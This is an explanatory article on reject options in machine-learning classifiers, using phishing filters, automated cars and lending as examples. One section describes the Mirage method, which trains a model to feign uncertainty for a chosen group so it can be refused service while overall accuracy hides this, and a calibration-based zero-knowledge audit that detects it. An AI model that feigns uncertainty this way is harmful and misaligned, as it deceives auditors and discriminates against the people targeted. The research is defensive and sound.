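# Explaining why a machine-learning system declined to decide: phishing filters, automated driving and other safety-critical uses

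## How a system rejects an input

A reject option is the part of a machine-learning system that decides whether to give or withhold a classification. A mail filter with a reject option can block a message as phishing (mail that tricks people into handing over passwords or money), deliver it, or decline to decide. Researchers call the third outcome rejection, or abstention. Rejection in this sense doesn't mean that a mail server bounces the message, and somebody still has to deal with it. Most classifiers have no reject option and return an answer for every input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. Designers add a reject option where a wrong answer does much more harm than a late one, as in medical diagnosis, fraud screening and automated driving.

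*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a filter that could send undecided mail either to the addressee, with a warning to take care, or to the company's IT security department, whose staff can investigate it and improve the filter. *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering* (Zhou, Yao and Luo, 2014) describes an older design that puts undecided mail in a "suspected" folder for the user to look through. The addressee knows whether a parcel is due, for example, while a security analyst knows what this month's attacks look like. Either of them might reasonably ask why the filter could not decide. In 2022 Artelt and colleagues knew of only one earlier work that tried to answer that question, and its method worked for only one family of classifiers.

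### Classifier, certainty score, threshold

Formally the arrangement has three pieces. A classifier h assigns a label to any input x. A certainty score r(x) is a number for how sure that classification is. A threshold θ is the value below which the system rejects:

output = h(x) if r(x) ≥ θ, otherwise no decision

Some authors, such as Rabanser in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), score uncertainty instead. This only reverses the direction of the scale, so the system accepts an input if its score is at or below the threshold.

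A small invented filter makes the pieces concrete. It reads three features of a mail, each on a scale from 0 to 1: link mismatch m (how far the real target of a link departs from the one on display), sender novelty n (how unfamiliar the sender is to this recipient) and urgent wording u. It combines them as

score = 4m + 3n + u − 4

and blocks the mail at 1 or more, delivers it at −1 or less, and rejects it anywhere in between. The sign of the score gives the class, its distance from zero is the certainty score, and the threshold is 1. Take a parcel notice whose link runs through a tracking service (m = 0.5), from a courier the recipient has seldom dealt with (n = 0.6), in mildly pressing language (u = 0.4). Its score is 2 + 1.8 + 0.4 − 4 = 0.2, so the filter rejects it. A small change to the mail that would have pushed the score out of the middle band is a counterfactual explanation of the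 rejection.

This filter uses the classifier's output to decide whether to reject an input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two other arrangements. In one, a gate in front of the classifier rejects inputs without using the classifier's output, so the reason for a rejection lies entirely in the gate. In the other, the designer trains a single model with "no decision" as an extra class, so the part that rejects cannot be separated from the part that classifies.

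### Setting the threshold by cost

The standard rule for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who gave its best-known statement in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). For each input, the system should take the action with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, a right answer has a loss of 0, any wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss c, so the system should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − c.

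Mail filtering needs a different loss for each kind of error, because a missed phishing mail does more damage than a good mail in the wrong folder. Suppose the loss is 10 for delivering a phishing mail, 1 for blocking a good mail, and 0.5 for human review of any mail. If p is the probability of phishing, the expected loss is 10p for delivering the mail and 1 − p for blocking it.

| Probability of phishing | Deliver | Block | Review | Cheapest |
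|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | deliver |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | review |
| 70% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | block |

Delivering a mail is better than review when 10p is under 0.5, or p is below 5%. Blocking it is better than review when 1 − p is under 0.5, or p is above 50%. Between 5% and 50%, the filter should reject the input and send the mail to a human. This range is asymmetric, so a mail that is 90% likely to be harmless still goes to a human, while the filter blocks one that is 60% likely to be phishing without review.

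Review is never worth using if it costs more than about 0.91. Without review, the filter would switch from delivering to blocking at p = 1/11, about 9%, where either action costs about 0.91. At any other p, one of the two costs less. The cost of review also has to include the reviewers' mistakes as well as their time. If 0.5 covers only their time and they let through one phishing mail in ten, then at p = 30% review costs 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, and blocking the mail, at 0.7, is the better choice.

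All of this assumes that p is correct. The paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The usual first remedy is calibration, which fits a curve, often S-shaped, to turn raw scores into probabilities. The invented filter would need this too, since its score of 0.2 is not a probability and its cut-offs at 1 and −1 were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

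Calibration cannot add detail that the scores lack, so a cost calculation to the nearest percent is wasted on coarse scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o (both since superseded), for the probability that a mail was phishing. Across a large public collection of mail, Claude returned only eleven different values and GPT-4o ten. GPT-4o returned no values between 0 and 0.1, so cut-offs of 5% and 9% would have sorted every mail identically.

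### Accuracy against coverage

A filter can make its decisions more accurate by making fewer of them. Hendrickx and colleagues measure accuracy and coverage separately. Accuracy is the share of decided inputs that the system gets right, and coverage is the share of all inputs that it decides.

Suppose a phishing filter classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly. Its owner then adds a reject option, and the filter rejects 200 emails, including 70 it had classified incorrectly and 130 it had classified correctly. Of the 800 emails it still decides, it gets 770 right. Accuracy rises from 90% to about 96%, while coverage drops to 80%.

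*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with a perfect ranking, in which every wrong verdict gets a lower certainty score than every right one. A perfect ranking would have let this filter reach 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 90%. Above 90%, the filter has to accept some wrong verdicts, and at 95% coverage the best possible accuracy is 900/950, or 94.7%. The ideal is out of reach where inputs are inherently ambiguous, but much of the usual shortfall comes from scores that put mails in the wrong order. Ordinary calibration does little to fix this, because it rescales the scores and leaves their order nearly unchanged. It can show the owner where the 5% line falls, but it doesn't improve the choice of mails on either side.

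*X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many right verdicts a filter discards when its reject option is strict enough to catch 95% of wrong ones, using a collection of text messages. For messages that the classifier had labelled spam, the best combination of classifier and score lost about 9% of the right verdicts. For messages labelled legitimate, the lowest loss was about 22%, which is a problem because wrongly labelling a message legitimate is the more harmful error. Missed spam often carries no strong spam-like signal, so both the classifier and the score have difficulty distinguishing it from ordinary mail.

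Small percentages turn into a good deal of work. Bista and colleagues give the example of a company that receives 50,000 mails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the filter sends 1% of the good mail to analysts, they have about 500 harmless messages to read every day, and at 1.5% they have about 750. Tightening the filter has its own price. In their tests a stricter cut-off for Claude's scores reduced the share of good mail flagged from 4% to 0.8%, and the share of bad mail caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o the catch fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they judged too low to use. (Most of the "bad" mail in the collection was ordinary spam, so these are only loosely figures about phishing.)

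*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two ways to choose a threshold when the system's owner cannot put a number on the harm errors cause. The owner can set the highest acceptable error rate and have the system decide as many inputs as that allows. Alternatively, the owner can set the share of inputs to decide, perhaps because the analysts can read only so many mails a day, and choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors within that share. The paper also describes systems that learn when to defer by estimating whether the human would do better than the machine. Such a system may decide a very doubtful mail itself if the analyst is no more likely to get it right.

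### Ambiguity and novelty

A system can be uncertain about an input for two different reasons. The input may fit two or more classes about equally well, which leads to ambiguity rejection, or it may be unlike the data the system learned from, which leads to novelty rejection.

The parcel notice above is ambiguous. The training mail may include thousands of very similar messages, some from couriers and some from thieves. The same problem arises in automated driving when an upright shape at the kerb at dusk could be a pedestrian or a post, even though the training data includes many examples of both.

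A system may reject an input for novelty, when little in its training data resembles it. For example, a phishing filter trained on suspicious links has little to compare with a calendar invitation that contains no link, only a phone number to call about an unpaid bill. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found that 22.3% of the phishing emails it examined used a route other than a web link, such as a phone call, a reply or an attachment, alone or alongside a link. For an automated vehicle, a novel input might be a carnival float crossing a junction, if nothing in the training data resembled one.

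A certainty score designed to detect ambiguity can miss novelty. For example, the invitation has no link (m = 0), a rather unfamiliar sender (n = 0.8) and some urgency (u = 0.5), so the invented filter scores it 2.4 + 0.5 − 4 = −1.1 and delivers it. No email without a link can score above 0, so the filter can never block one. Large models have a similar problem. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, cite the finding that many neural networks give high-confidence answers on inputs far from anything in their training data. Designers therefore often handle novelty with a separate gate that checks only how unusual the input is. In a medical example from Hendrickx and colleagues, a model trained on adult patients to score sleep stages was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children, and a novelty gate rejected most of the children's recordings.

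The remedies differ too, which matters to whoever has to improve the filter. Labelled examples of phone-number lures should help with the invitation. More parcel notices probably won't help with the parcel notice if the three features cannot tell the good ones from the bad. It needs a new feature, such as whether the recipient has ordered anything. (There is an in-between case, in which the features would suffice but the model is too simple to use them. Hendrickx and colleagues count that as ambiguity as well.)

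### Conformal credibility

Artelt and colleagues use a certainty score called credibility in their experiments. It comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that scores a new case by its rank among earlier cases with known labels.

The owner first sets aside a calibration set of labelled messages, say 99, that were not used in training. A strangeness measure then scores how badly a label fits a message. Artelt and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the classifier's probability for that label from its highest probability for any other label. When scored with its true label, a message has a strangeness near −1 if the classifier was confident and correct, and near 1 if it was confident and wrong.

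Suppose the classifier gives a new mail a 55% probability of phishing. With the label "phishing", the mail's strangeness is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. If 4 of the 99 calibration mails are at least as strange, the label's p-value is 4/(99 + 1), or 0.04. With the label "legitimate", the strangeness is 0.10. If 3 calibration mails are at least as strange, the p-value is 0.03. Credibility is the larger p-value, 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.1 the filter rejects the mail. Bista and colleagues use the more common formula, which also counts the new mail itself. That would give a credibility of 5/100, and the filter would still reject the mail.

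Unlike most certainty scores, credibility has a known limit on how often it should be low. If new mail comes from the same source as the calibration mail, at most about a tenth of it should have credibility below 0.1, as *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (2016) explains for chemical compound screening. A much larger share suggests that the mail has changed. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), which covers malicious software detection, therefore treats credibility as a measure of how relevant the training data are to a prediction.

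That reading depends on the strangeness measure, and the one in the example supports it poorly because it is based only on the margin between the two labels' probabilities. The 55% mail got a low credibility because the two probabilities were close, but it may resemble a thousand training mails. A mail unlike anything in training would pass easily if the classifier happened to give it a 99% probability of phishing, because its strangeness would be −0.98.

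The same difficulty affects the method in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), which keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level. If exactly one label remains, the system decides. If both remain, the result is an ambiguity rejection, and if neither does, a novelty rejection. At a level of 0.1, neither label remains for the 55% mail, so it counts as novel. At 0.02, both remain and the same mail counts as ambiguous. At 0.035, only "phishing" remains and the filter blocks it. Under this method, the type of rejection depends partly on the settings, so anyone who gives it as the reason for a rejection should know which strangeness measure and which level produced it.

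A low confidence score may not reflect real uncertainty. Rabanser showed that an operator can train a model to produce low confidence scores for chosen groups of people while keeping its overall accuracy high. The operator can then refuse those people service and present the refusal as caution.

### When the system is a car

A phishing filter can put an email it declines to classify in a folder, since the email will be the same an hour later. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so the system must still control its movement when the classifier declines to identify a shape at the kerb. Khokhar and colleagues describe rejection as shifting responsibility from the classifier to the system around it. In their example, a car with an uncertain reading of a road sign can check it against GPS data or alert the driver to take control. In Rabanser's example, a car in dense fog or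 heavy rain slows down or comes to a safe stop.

When a classifier in an automated car rejects an input, the car can respond in several ways. It may just slow down and gather more images, and the passengers may never learn of the rejection. It may issue a takeover request, a signal that the human must resume driving. It may try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. A driverless car may also send a question to remote assistance staff, who can answer it or suggest a path but do not steer the car.

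Chow's rule is harder to apply to automated driving. Its simple form assigns the same penalty to every rejection, but the harm from stopping a car depends on where it is. Stopping in a car park does almost no harm, while stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a collision. Khokhar and colleagues tested nine designs for classifiers that can reject, using tabular and image data, and found that the designs mainly turned wrong answers into rejections rather than right answers. That is usually a clear gain for mail, since a person can read the message later, but for a car it is a gain only if the fallback is safer than the guess would have been.

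Takeover requests and calls to remote staff are also less specific signs of rejection than an undecided email. A car may ask its driver to take over because a sensor has failed, dirt covers a camera, or the road ahead lies outside the conditions its makers designed it for. All of these can happen without a classifier producing a low certainty score, so a count of such requests and calls will include many events that were not rejections.

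## Arguments for and against explaining rejections

Most arguments for explaining rejections come from André Artelt, Barbara Hammer and their colleagues at Bielefeld University. Researchers have built many methods for explaining why a classifier chose a label, but the reject option is a separate function. Artelt and Hammer (2022) argue in *Even if* that users have to understand the reject option before they can trust it. They add that explaining why a phishing filter could not decide would help whoever has to improve it.

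### Why explaining the label is not enough

The parcel notice from the invented filter shows the difference. Its score of 0.2 leans slightly towards phishing, mostly because of the link mismatch. Someone who asks why it leans that way could correctly be told that a mismatch of 0.44 instead of 0.5 would have tipped the score the other way, to −0.04. But the filter would have declined to decide on the altered mail too. It would have reached a decision only if the mismatch had fallen to 0.2, where the filter delivers the mail, or risen to 0.7, where it blocks it.

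Explaining which way the classifier leaned also leaves out the threshold, which in the earlier cost example came from the owner's priorities and not from the mail. If the certainty score is credibility, the rejection depends on the calibration mails too. If the owner replaced them, the filter could decide a mail it previously rejected, even with the same classifier.

The strength of the argument depends on the system's design. It is strongest for a gate in front of the classifier, where the classifier has no leaning to explain, and weakest when "no decision" is simply one more class. The invented filter falls in between, and one short note giving its score and both cut-offs could answer both questions. A rejection therefore raises its own question, but not every system needs a second explanation tool to answer it.

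### What people could do with an explanation

An explanation is most practical for helping an analyst choose what to do next. If the filter declined to decide because the parcel notice was ambiguous, the analyst needs a fact that the filter lacked. Studying the link and sender again may get no further than the filter did, but asking the addressee about recent orders could settle the matter. If the mail was novel, somebody has to find out what it is. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of novelty, including a situation that the training data never covered, a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, a broken sensor and a gradual change in the data. An analyst who knows that nothing in training resembled the mail might look for copies in other mailboxes.

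Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, give the example of a model for early cancer detection that rejects a patient's sample because the combination of blood values is very unusual. A doctor could respond by repeating the test. If the values were instead midway between healthy and ill, that would be a reason to order a different test. The explanation is useful only if the doctor would respond differently to different reasons, so a clinic that repeats every rejected test anyway gains nothing from it.

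Developers could use explanations to decide whether the filter needs more examples or new features, but a single explanation is weak evidence for either. They would want to know how often each reason comes up over thousands of rejections, and would need some assurance that the explanations identify the right features.

Judging when to trust the filter is harder. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that most explanation methods are heuristic, so nobody can fully trust their output. Users also get explanations only for rejected mail. The invented filter wrongly delivered the calendar invitation, and a user who had read fifty sensible explanations of other mails would have had no warning.

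Finally, people outside the organisation could use explanations to hold the system's operator to account, but only if the operator is honest about its reasons. This reliance on the operator's honesty is a serious problem in lending.

All four uses are guesses about how people will behave, and arguments about the structure of a reject option cannot confirm them. An analyst who reads "unlike anything in training" might search other mailboxes, or might be ignoring the explanation by the second week. Artelt and colleagues tested their explanations only by computation, and wrote that it remains unclear whether people would find them useful and that a user study is needed.

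### Objections

It may be enough for a system to report that it was too uncertain to decide. A phishing filter that does this hasn't labelled the email as phishing, and the analyst will open it whatever the explanation. An uncertainty score on its own is accurate, takes almost no effort to provide and cannot mislead by pointing to the wrong feature. This argument is persuasive where every rejection gets the same treatment, as when a car's classifier waits a fraction of a second for another image. It is less persuasive where a rejection delays somebody's loan, or where the next step depends on the cause. Even these cases justify only a short reason, and the word "ambiguous" or "novel" might convey most of what is needed.

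A reason may also anchor the reviewer, pulling their judgement towards the first thing they read. An analyst who learns that a slightly larger link mismatch would have led to a block may start looking for phishing. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two designs for a model that helps a human decide. One withholds uncertain predictions, and the other shows them with a yellow warning flag. Withholding a prediction removes the anchor but discards information that could improve a borderline decision. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds and leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

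A compromise between those designs is to show the reviewer the reason for the rejection but not the prediction. The explanation can describe which changes would have led to a block and which to delivery, or the reviewer can write down a first opinion before opening it. Some anchoring will remain, since reviewers will look at the link if the explanation mentions it. A warning may not help much either. Sargeant and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required five written warnings with any report from COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. They doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical of a score they have already seen.

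Reading an explanation also takes time. If analysts receive 500 harmless mails a day and spend 20 seconds on each explanation, that adds nearly three hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the explanations prevent. In the earlier cost example, at a 30% probability of phishing, review cost 0.8 and blocking 0.7. Suppose an explanation adds 0.05 to the cost of each review and cuts the reviewer's misses from one phishing mail in ten to one in 25. Review then costs 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.67 and becomes the better choice. If the misses fall only to one in 12, review costs 0.8, the same as without an explanation. A driver with only a few seconds to take the wheel has no time to read an explanation, though an engineer can study it afterwards.

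### Evasion and different reasons for different people

An explanation that helps an honest person get a decision can also help a dishonest one. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as feedback on what to change to avoid rejection, and a thief can use that feedback as well as a loan applicant can.

An obvious reply for mail is that the sender need not see the explanation. The addressee could get practical advice, such as to check the delivery on the courier's own website. The analyst could get the type of rejection, the features behind it and some similar past mails, and the developer could get totals over many rejections. This answers most of the objection, because an unknown sender has little claim to a reason, but two problems remain. A thief can also be a customer of a public mail service, so the addressee's version should include what to check and leave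 out what the filter measures. An honest courier whose notices keep ending up in review also has a fair interest in knowing why, and the operator could explain once it has confirmed who is asking.

Lending is harder because the applicant has both the best claim to an explanation and the strongest motive to exploit it, so separate versions of the explanation don't solve the problem.

In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study how people, such as spammers, adapt to a system that can decline to decide. They model this as a game in which the operator announces its rule and people then use resources to change how they appear to the system. These changes don't affect people's true quality, and people gain only from a favourable decision.

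In the simplest case, true quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and only people above 0 deserve a favourable decision. Suppose it is not worth anyone's effort to change their apparent quality by more than 1. Without a reject option, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and passes. They are a quarter of the population, so if each error adds a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.25. If the system instead rejects everyone who appears to lie between −1 and 1, with a loss of 0.3 per rejection, nobody below 0 can profitably reach 1. The same quarter is rejected, and the expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. This figure does not reflect that qualified people between 0 and 1 now also have to exaggerate to get a decision.

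The deterrent fails when manipulation is easy. If anyone can easily cross the whole rejection range, unqualified people manipulate as much as before or more, because the threshold they must reach is higher. Even then, the best possible reject option never leaves the operator worse off, since the operator could choose never to reject. Rewording an email takes very little effort, so a reject option should provide little deterrence in a filter that relies on wording.

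These results come from theory and simulation. Because the people in the model already know the rule, the model can't measure how much an explanation reveals. It does suggest that an operator who publishes reasons should set the threshold as if everyone knew it.

### Feigned uncertainty

Operators can also feign uncertainty. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them to a complicated review that deters many. A regulator sees few refusals and has little reason to suspect discrimination.

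They built a training method called Mirage to show that this is feasible. It trains the model as usual except on a chosen group, where it pushes the model towards nearly even probabilities, with a small advantage for the correct answer. With two classes and the setting they used for loan data, the target is 60% for the correct class and 40% for the other. The model still gives the correct answer, but its certainty score drops, so a threshold above 60% rejects the group.

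In the loan test, the targets were people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have detected the change.

An honest explanation might reveal that a lender's system treats applicants unfairly. For example, a 34-year-old who learned that the system would have made a decision if they had been 36 would have good grounds for complaint. But there are often several valid explanations for one rejection, which Artelt and Hammer call the Rashomon effect, and the lender could choose one that mentions only the credit score. They also describe an "evil" use of semifactual explanations, which list sizeable changes that would have made no difference. An applicant who hears that an extra $500 a month would not have helped may conclude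 that no other change would help either.

Confidential Guardian instead checks the scores over many cases. An auditor collects a reference set of cases with known outcomes and sorts the model's answers into bands by confidence. In each band, the average confidence should be close to the share of correct answers. If the model gives 60% confidence to 100 applicants, about 60 of its answers should be right. If 94 are right, the scores understate how reliable the model is for those people, and the auditor has reason to investigate. In the loan test, the model was right about 94% of the time in the targeted group, but the gap in the affected band was only 11 percentage points, presumably because the band also contained applicants who were hard to classify.

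The lender could invent better scores for the audit, so it has to commit to one model and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that the scores came from the committed model and that the gap in every band is within the auditor's limit. The auditor learns nothing else about the model. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a large image model, it took 333 seconds per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days.

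The check can miss abuse if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. It can also flag an honest lender, because models' scores are often badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as grounds for further investigation, not proof of intent.

### Unequal rejection without intent

Rejections can affect some groups more than others even when the operator is honest. Sargeant and colleagues explain that predictions tend to be less certain for people who are poorly represented in the training data, so a single threshold sends more of them to manual review. One of two applicants who are equally likely to repay a loan may therefore face a slower process that depends more on the individual loan officer.

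Deferral makes sense if the human is likely to do better than the model on the deferred cases. A security analyst can investigate an email, but a loan officer cannot predict next year's default any better than the model can. An explanation helps most when the reviewer can find the missing information.

Reject options can also widen the gap in error rates between groups among the cases the system still decides. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) tested this on US data with a classifier that predicts whether a person's income is high or low. When the system rejected the least certain 20% of cases, accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the rate at which it wrongly predicted a low income for high earners fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The difference in this rate between white men and black women reached 40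 percentage points, more than with no reject option.

Their alternative rejects predictions that may be unfair as well as those that are uncertain. It looks for groups that get a low-income prediction unusually often, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. For a person in such a group, it finds the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the shares with high incomes in the two sets of ten differ by more than 30 percentage points, it marks the prediction as possibly unfair. With this method, the largest difference between groups fell to 20 percentage points, and accuracy was 80%.

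The system shows the reviewer the comparison as the reason for the rejection. Lenders and colleagues describe two women whose predictions the system rejected because of the same group pattern. Many of the white men in the first woman's comparison had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her low-income prediction. The men in the second woman's comparison matched her on both, so a reviewer might overturn hers. The explanation could therefore change the reviewer's decision, since the group pattern alone would not have distinguished the two cases. But this is only an illustration, and the user studies have not yet been done. Another drawback is that the system automatically reverses predictions that are both uncertain and possibly unfair, so no reviewer sees the comparison in those cases.

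### A system-level account for developers

Developers also need to know why their reject option doesn't improve accuracy more. The earlier filter with 80% coverage fell 3.75 percentage points short of what a perfect ranking would have given. Rabanser and Papernot trace such a shortfall to five sources:

shortfall ≤ inherent noise + limited model + wrong ranking + small samples + optimisation and data shift

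| Source | What it could mean for a phishing filter | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent noise | Good and bad mails have the same features, or people label them inconsistently | Repeat the labelling; use training methods that tolerate wrong labels |
| Limited model | The model is too simple to capture how features combine | Use a larger model, or train it to imitate a stronger one |
| Wrong ranking | Some wrong verdicts have higher certainty scores than right ones | Combine several models, or learn a better certainty score |
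| Small samples | The test set is too small to set the threshold reliably | Collect more test mails |
| Optimisation and data shift | Training stopped short of the best fit, or the mail has changed | Improve the training; adapt the model to the new mail |

The small-sample term shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so four times as many test mails would halve it. Rabanser and Papernot studied the other terms in experiments, mainly on images. Larger networks came closer to the ideal than small ones, and combining five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall more than adjusting a single network's scores. In a cancer detection task, the shortfall grew when the test images came from a different hospital.

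This gives a developer a way to choose between, for example, paying for more labels and training a larger model. The breakdown is not exact, because the formula only sets an upper limit on the shortfall, so the five terms can add up to more than the actual shortfall. The terms also affect each other. A larger model often ranks its answers better too, so a developer may not be able to tell which term an improvement came from. The formula also counts every error equally. A mail filter would need a version that weights errors differently, which Rabanser and Papernot leave to future work.

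## Computer tests: explaining a rejection by changing the input

A rejection can be explained with a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have led to a decision. Changing the parcel notice's link mismatch m from 0.5 gives two counterfactuals. At 0.7, the score reaches 1 and the filter blocks the notice, and at 0.2, the score falls to −1 and the filter delivers it.

Changing the urgency of the wording would not have made the filter decide. The score is 0.8 with the most urgent wording possible (u = 1) and −0.2 with no urgency. "Even if the mail had been as urgent as possible, the filter would not have decided" is therefore a semifactual explanation.

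### Two directions

A blocked mail has only delivery as an alternative, but an undecided mail could be either blocked or delivered, so somebody has to choose which outcome to explain. Software that looks for the smallest change would report only the change that gets the mail blocked, because m needs to rise by 0.2 for blocking and fall by 0.3 for delivery. Seeing only that explanation could bias an analyst towards judging the mail to be phishing.

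The nearest outcome also depends on the cut-offs, so it can change even when the mail and the classifier stay the same. If the owner raised the cut-off for blocking from 1 to 2, m would have to reach 0.95 for the mail to be blocked, and delivery would become the nearer outcome.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) considers explanations where more than one alternative outcome is possible, and suggests asking users which outcome they expected or trying to predict it. Someone waiting for a parcel presumably wants to know why the email about it was not delivered. An analyst doesn't expect either outcome, and should see why the email was not delivered and why it was not blocked.

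### Prototype-based classifiers

A prototype-based classifier stores a few typical points for each class, called prototypes, and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. Artelt and colleagues studied learning vector quantization, a family of these classifiers that learns where to put the prototypes and, in the version they tested, how heavily to weight each feature. To explain why the system rejected an input x, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

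minimise the total change from x to x′, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

The total change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the certainty score r. Let d₁ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and d₂ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Artelt and colleagues tested three scores:

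- relative similarity, (d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁)
- distance to the boundary between the classes, which is d₂ − d₁ divided by twice the squared distance between the two prototypes
- the estimated probability of the most likely class

Suppose a filter measures mail on a single scale, with a prototype for legitimate mail at 0 and one for phishing at 1.

| Position of the mail | Relative similarity | Distance to boundary |
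|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

Relative similarity is low for an email halfway between the prototypes and for one far from both, so it can lead to rejections for either ambiguity or novelty. A system that uses distance to the boundary instead would assign very high certainty to the email far from both prototypes and so would not reject it.

To compute a counterfactual for relative similarity, the algorithm picks one prototype as the target, and the condition becomes (1 − θ)d₂ ≥ (1 + θ)d₁. Both distances contain squares of the features, and these squares don't cancel, so the inputs that satisfy the condition form a rounded region around the target. With θ = 0.5, the region around the legitimate prototype runs from −1.37 to 0.37, so a mail at 0.4 needs to move only to 0.37. Finding the smallest change that reaches the region is a convex quadratic problem,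 so a standard solver can find the true minimum efficiently. The algorithm solves one such problem for each prototype and keeps the smallest change.

With distance to the boundary, the squares cancel. The region has flat edges, and the problem becomes a linear program, which is faster still.

Rejections based on the probability score are much harder to explain. The system trains a separate classifier for every pair of classes, converts their relative similarities into probabilities with S-shaped curves, and combines the results. The resulting condition isn't convex, so a general-purpose search may find a poor answer or none. Artelt and colleagues also offer an approximation that splits the problem into many convex ones. Its answers always reach the threshold, but they may not be the smallest changes possible. With ten classes and three prototypes per class, it solves 270 problems, compared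 with ten for the direct approach.

The tests used four data sets: chemical measurements of 178 wines, 569 breast cancer samples, records of 118 patients for predicting liver fibrosis, and more than 50,000 pregnancy records for detecting chromosomal abnormalities. Each data set has 12 to 30 features. Counterfactuals based on distance to the boundary changed two to four features on average. Those based on the probability score changed, on average, about 26 of the 30 breast cancer features and nearly all of the wine and fibrosis features. The direct approach to the probability score reached the threshold in only 40% to 45% of cases on three of the four data sets.

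A counterfactual with a long list of changes can be valid but explain very little to a doctor. A developer who needs readable explanations may therefore have to consider readability when choosing the certainty score.

### Local surrogates for any classifier

The prototype method needs to know how the classifier works. Artelt and colleagues also developed one that needs only the system's answers. It fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the system near one input, in four steps:

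1. Create many slightly altered copies of the rejected input.
2. Run each copy through the system and label it "rejected" or "decided".
3. Fit a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict these labels.
4. Take the explanation from the tree.

The last step can produce two kinds of explanation. One is a list of important features, ranked by how well the tree's splits on them separate rejected copies from decided ones. The other is a counterfactual for the tree, the smallest change that moves the input to a "decided" branch.

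The size of the alterations matters a great deal. If the copies of the parcel notice differ from it by no more than 0.05 in each feature, their scores run from −0.2 to 0.6. The filter rejects all of them, so the tree has no decided copies to contrast with the rejected ones. With larger alterations, some copies get a decision, but the tree then has to approximate the filter over a wider area. The edges of the undecided band are slanted because they depend on a weighted sum of three features, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate them with steps.

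The tree's counterfactual may therefore be wrong for the actual filter. Suppose the tree puts the edge at m = 0.66. The filter's real score there is 0.84, so it would still decline to decide. The developer can catch this error by running the altered mail through the filter once. (*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* avoids the problem for linear models with explanations that guarantee the outcome.)

Artelt and colleagues tested the method with three types of classifier on the same four data sets, using conformal credibility as the certainty score. They counted the tree as accurate when it also labelled the original input "rejected". Accuracy ranged from 31% for one classifier on the fibrosis data to 100% for another on the breast cancer data.

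Even the 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a tree that labels everything "rejected" would also score 100%. For the same classifier and data, the average counterfactual changed only 0.52 features, so in some cases no feature changed. That could happen if the tree had been trained only on rejected copies. A better check would also test the tree on new copies that the system did not reject.

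### Semifactual explanations

A semifactual is useful for ruling things out. An analyst who learns that the wording could not have settled the parcel notice can concentrate on the link and the sender. Artelt and Hammer compute semifactuals by minimising a loss, a number that gets larger the further a candidate is from what they want. The loss adds up these parts:

| Part of the loss | What raises it |
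|---|---|
| Still rejected | The altered input reaches the threshold |
| No less certain | The altered input has a lower certainty score than the original |
| Large change | The altered input is close to the original |
| Few features | The change involves more than a set number of features |
| Diversity | The change uses a feature from an earlier semifactual |

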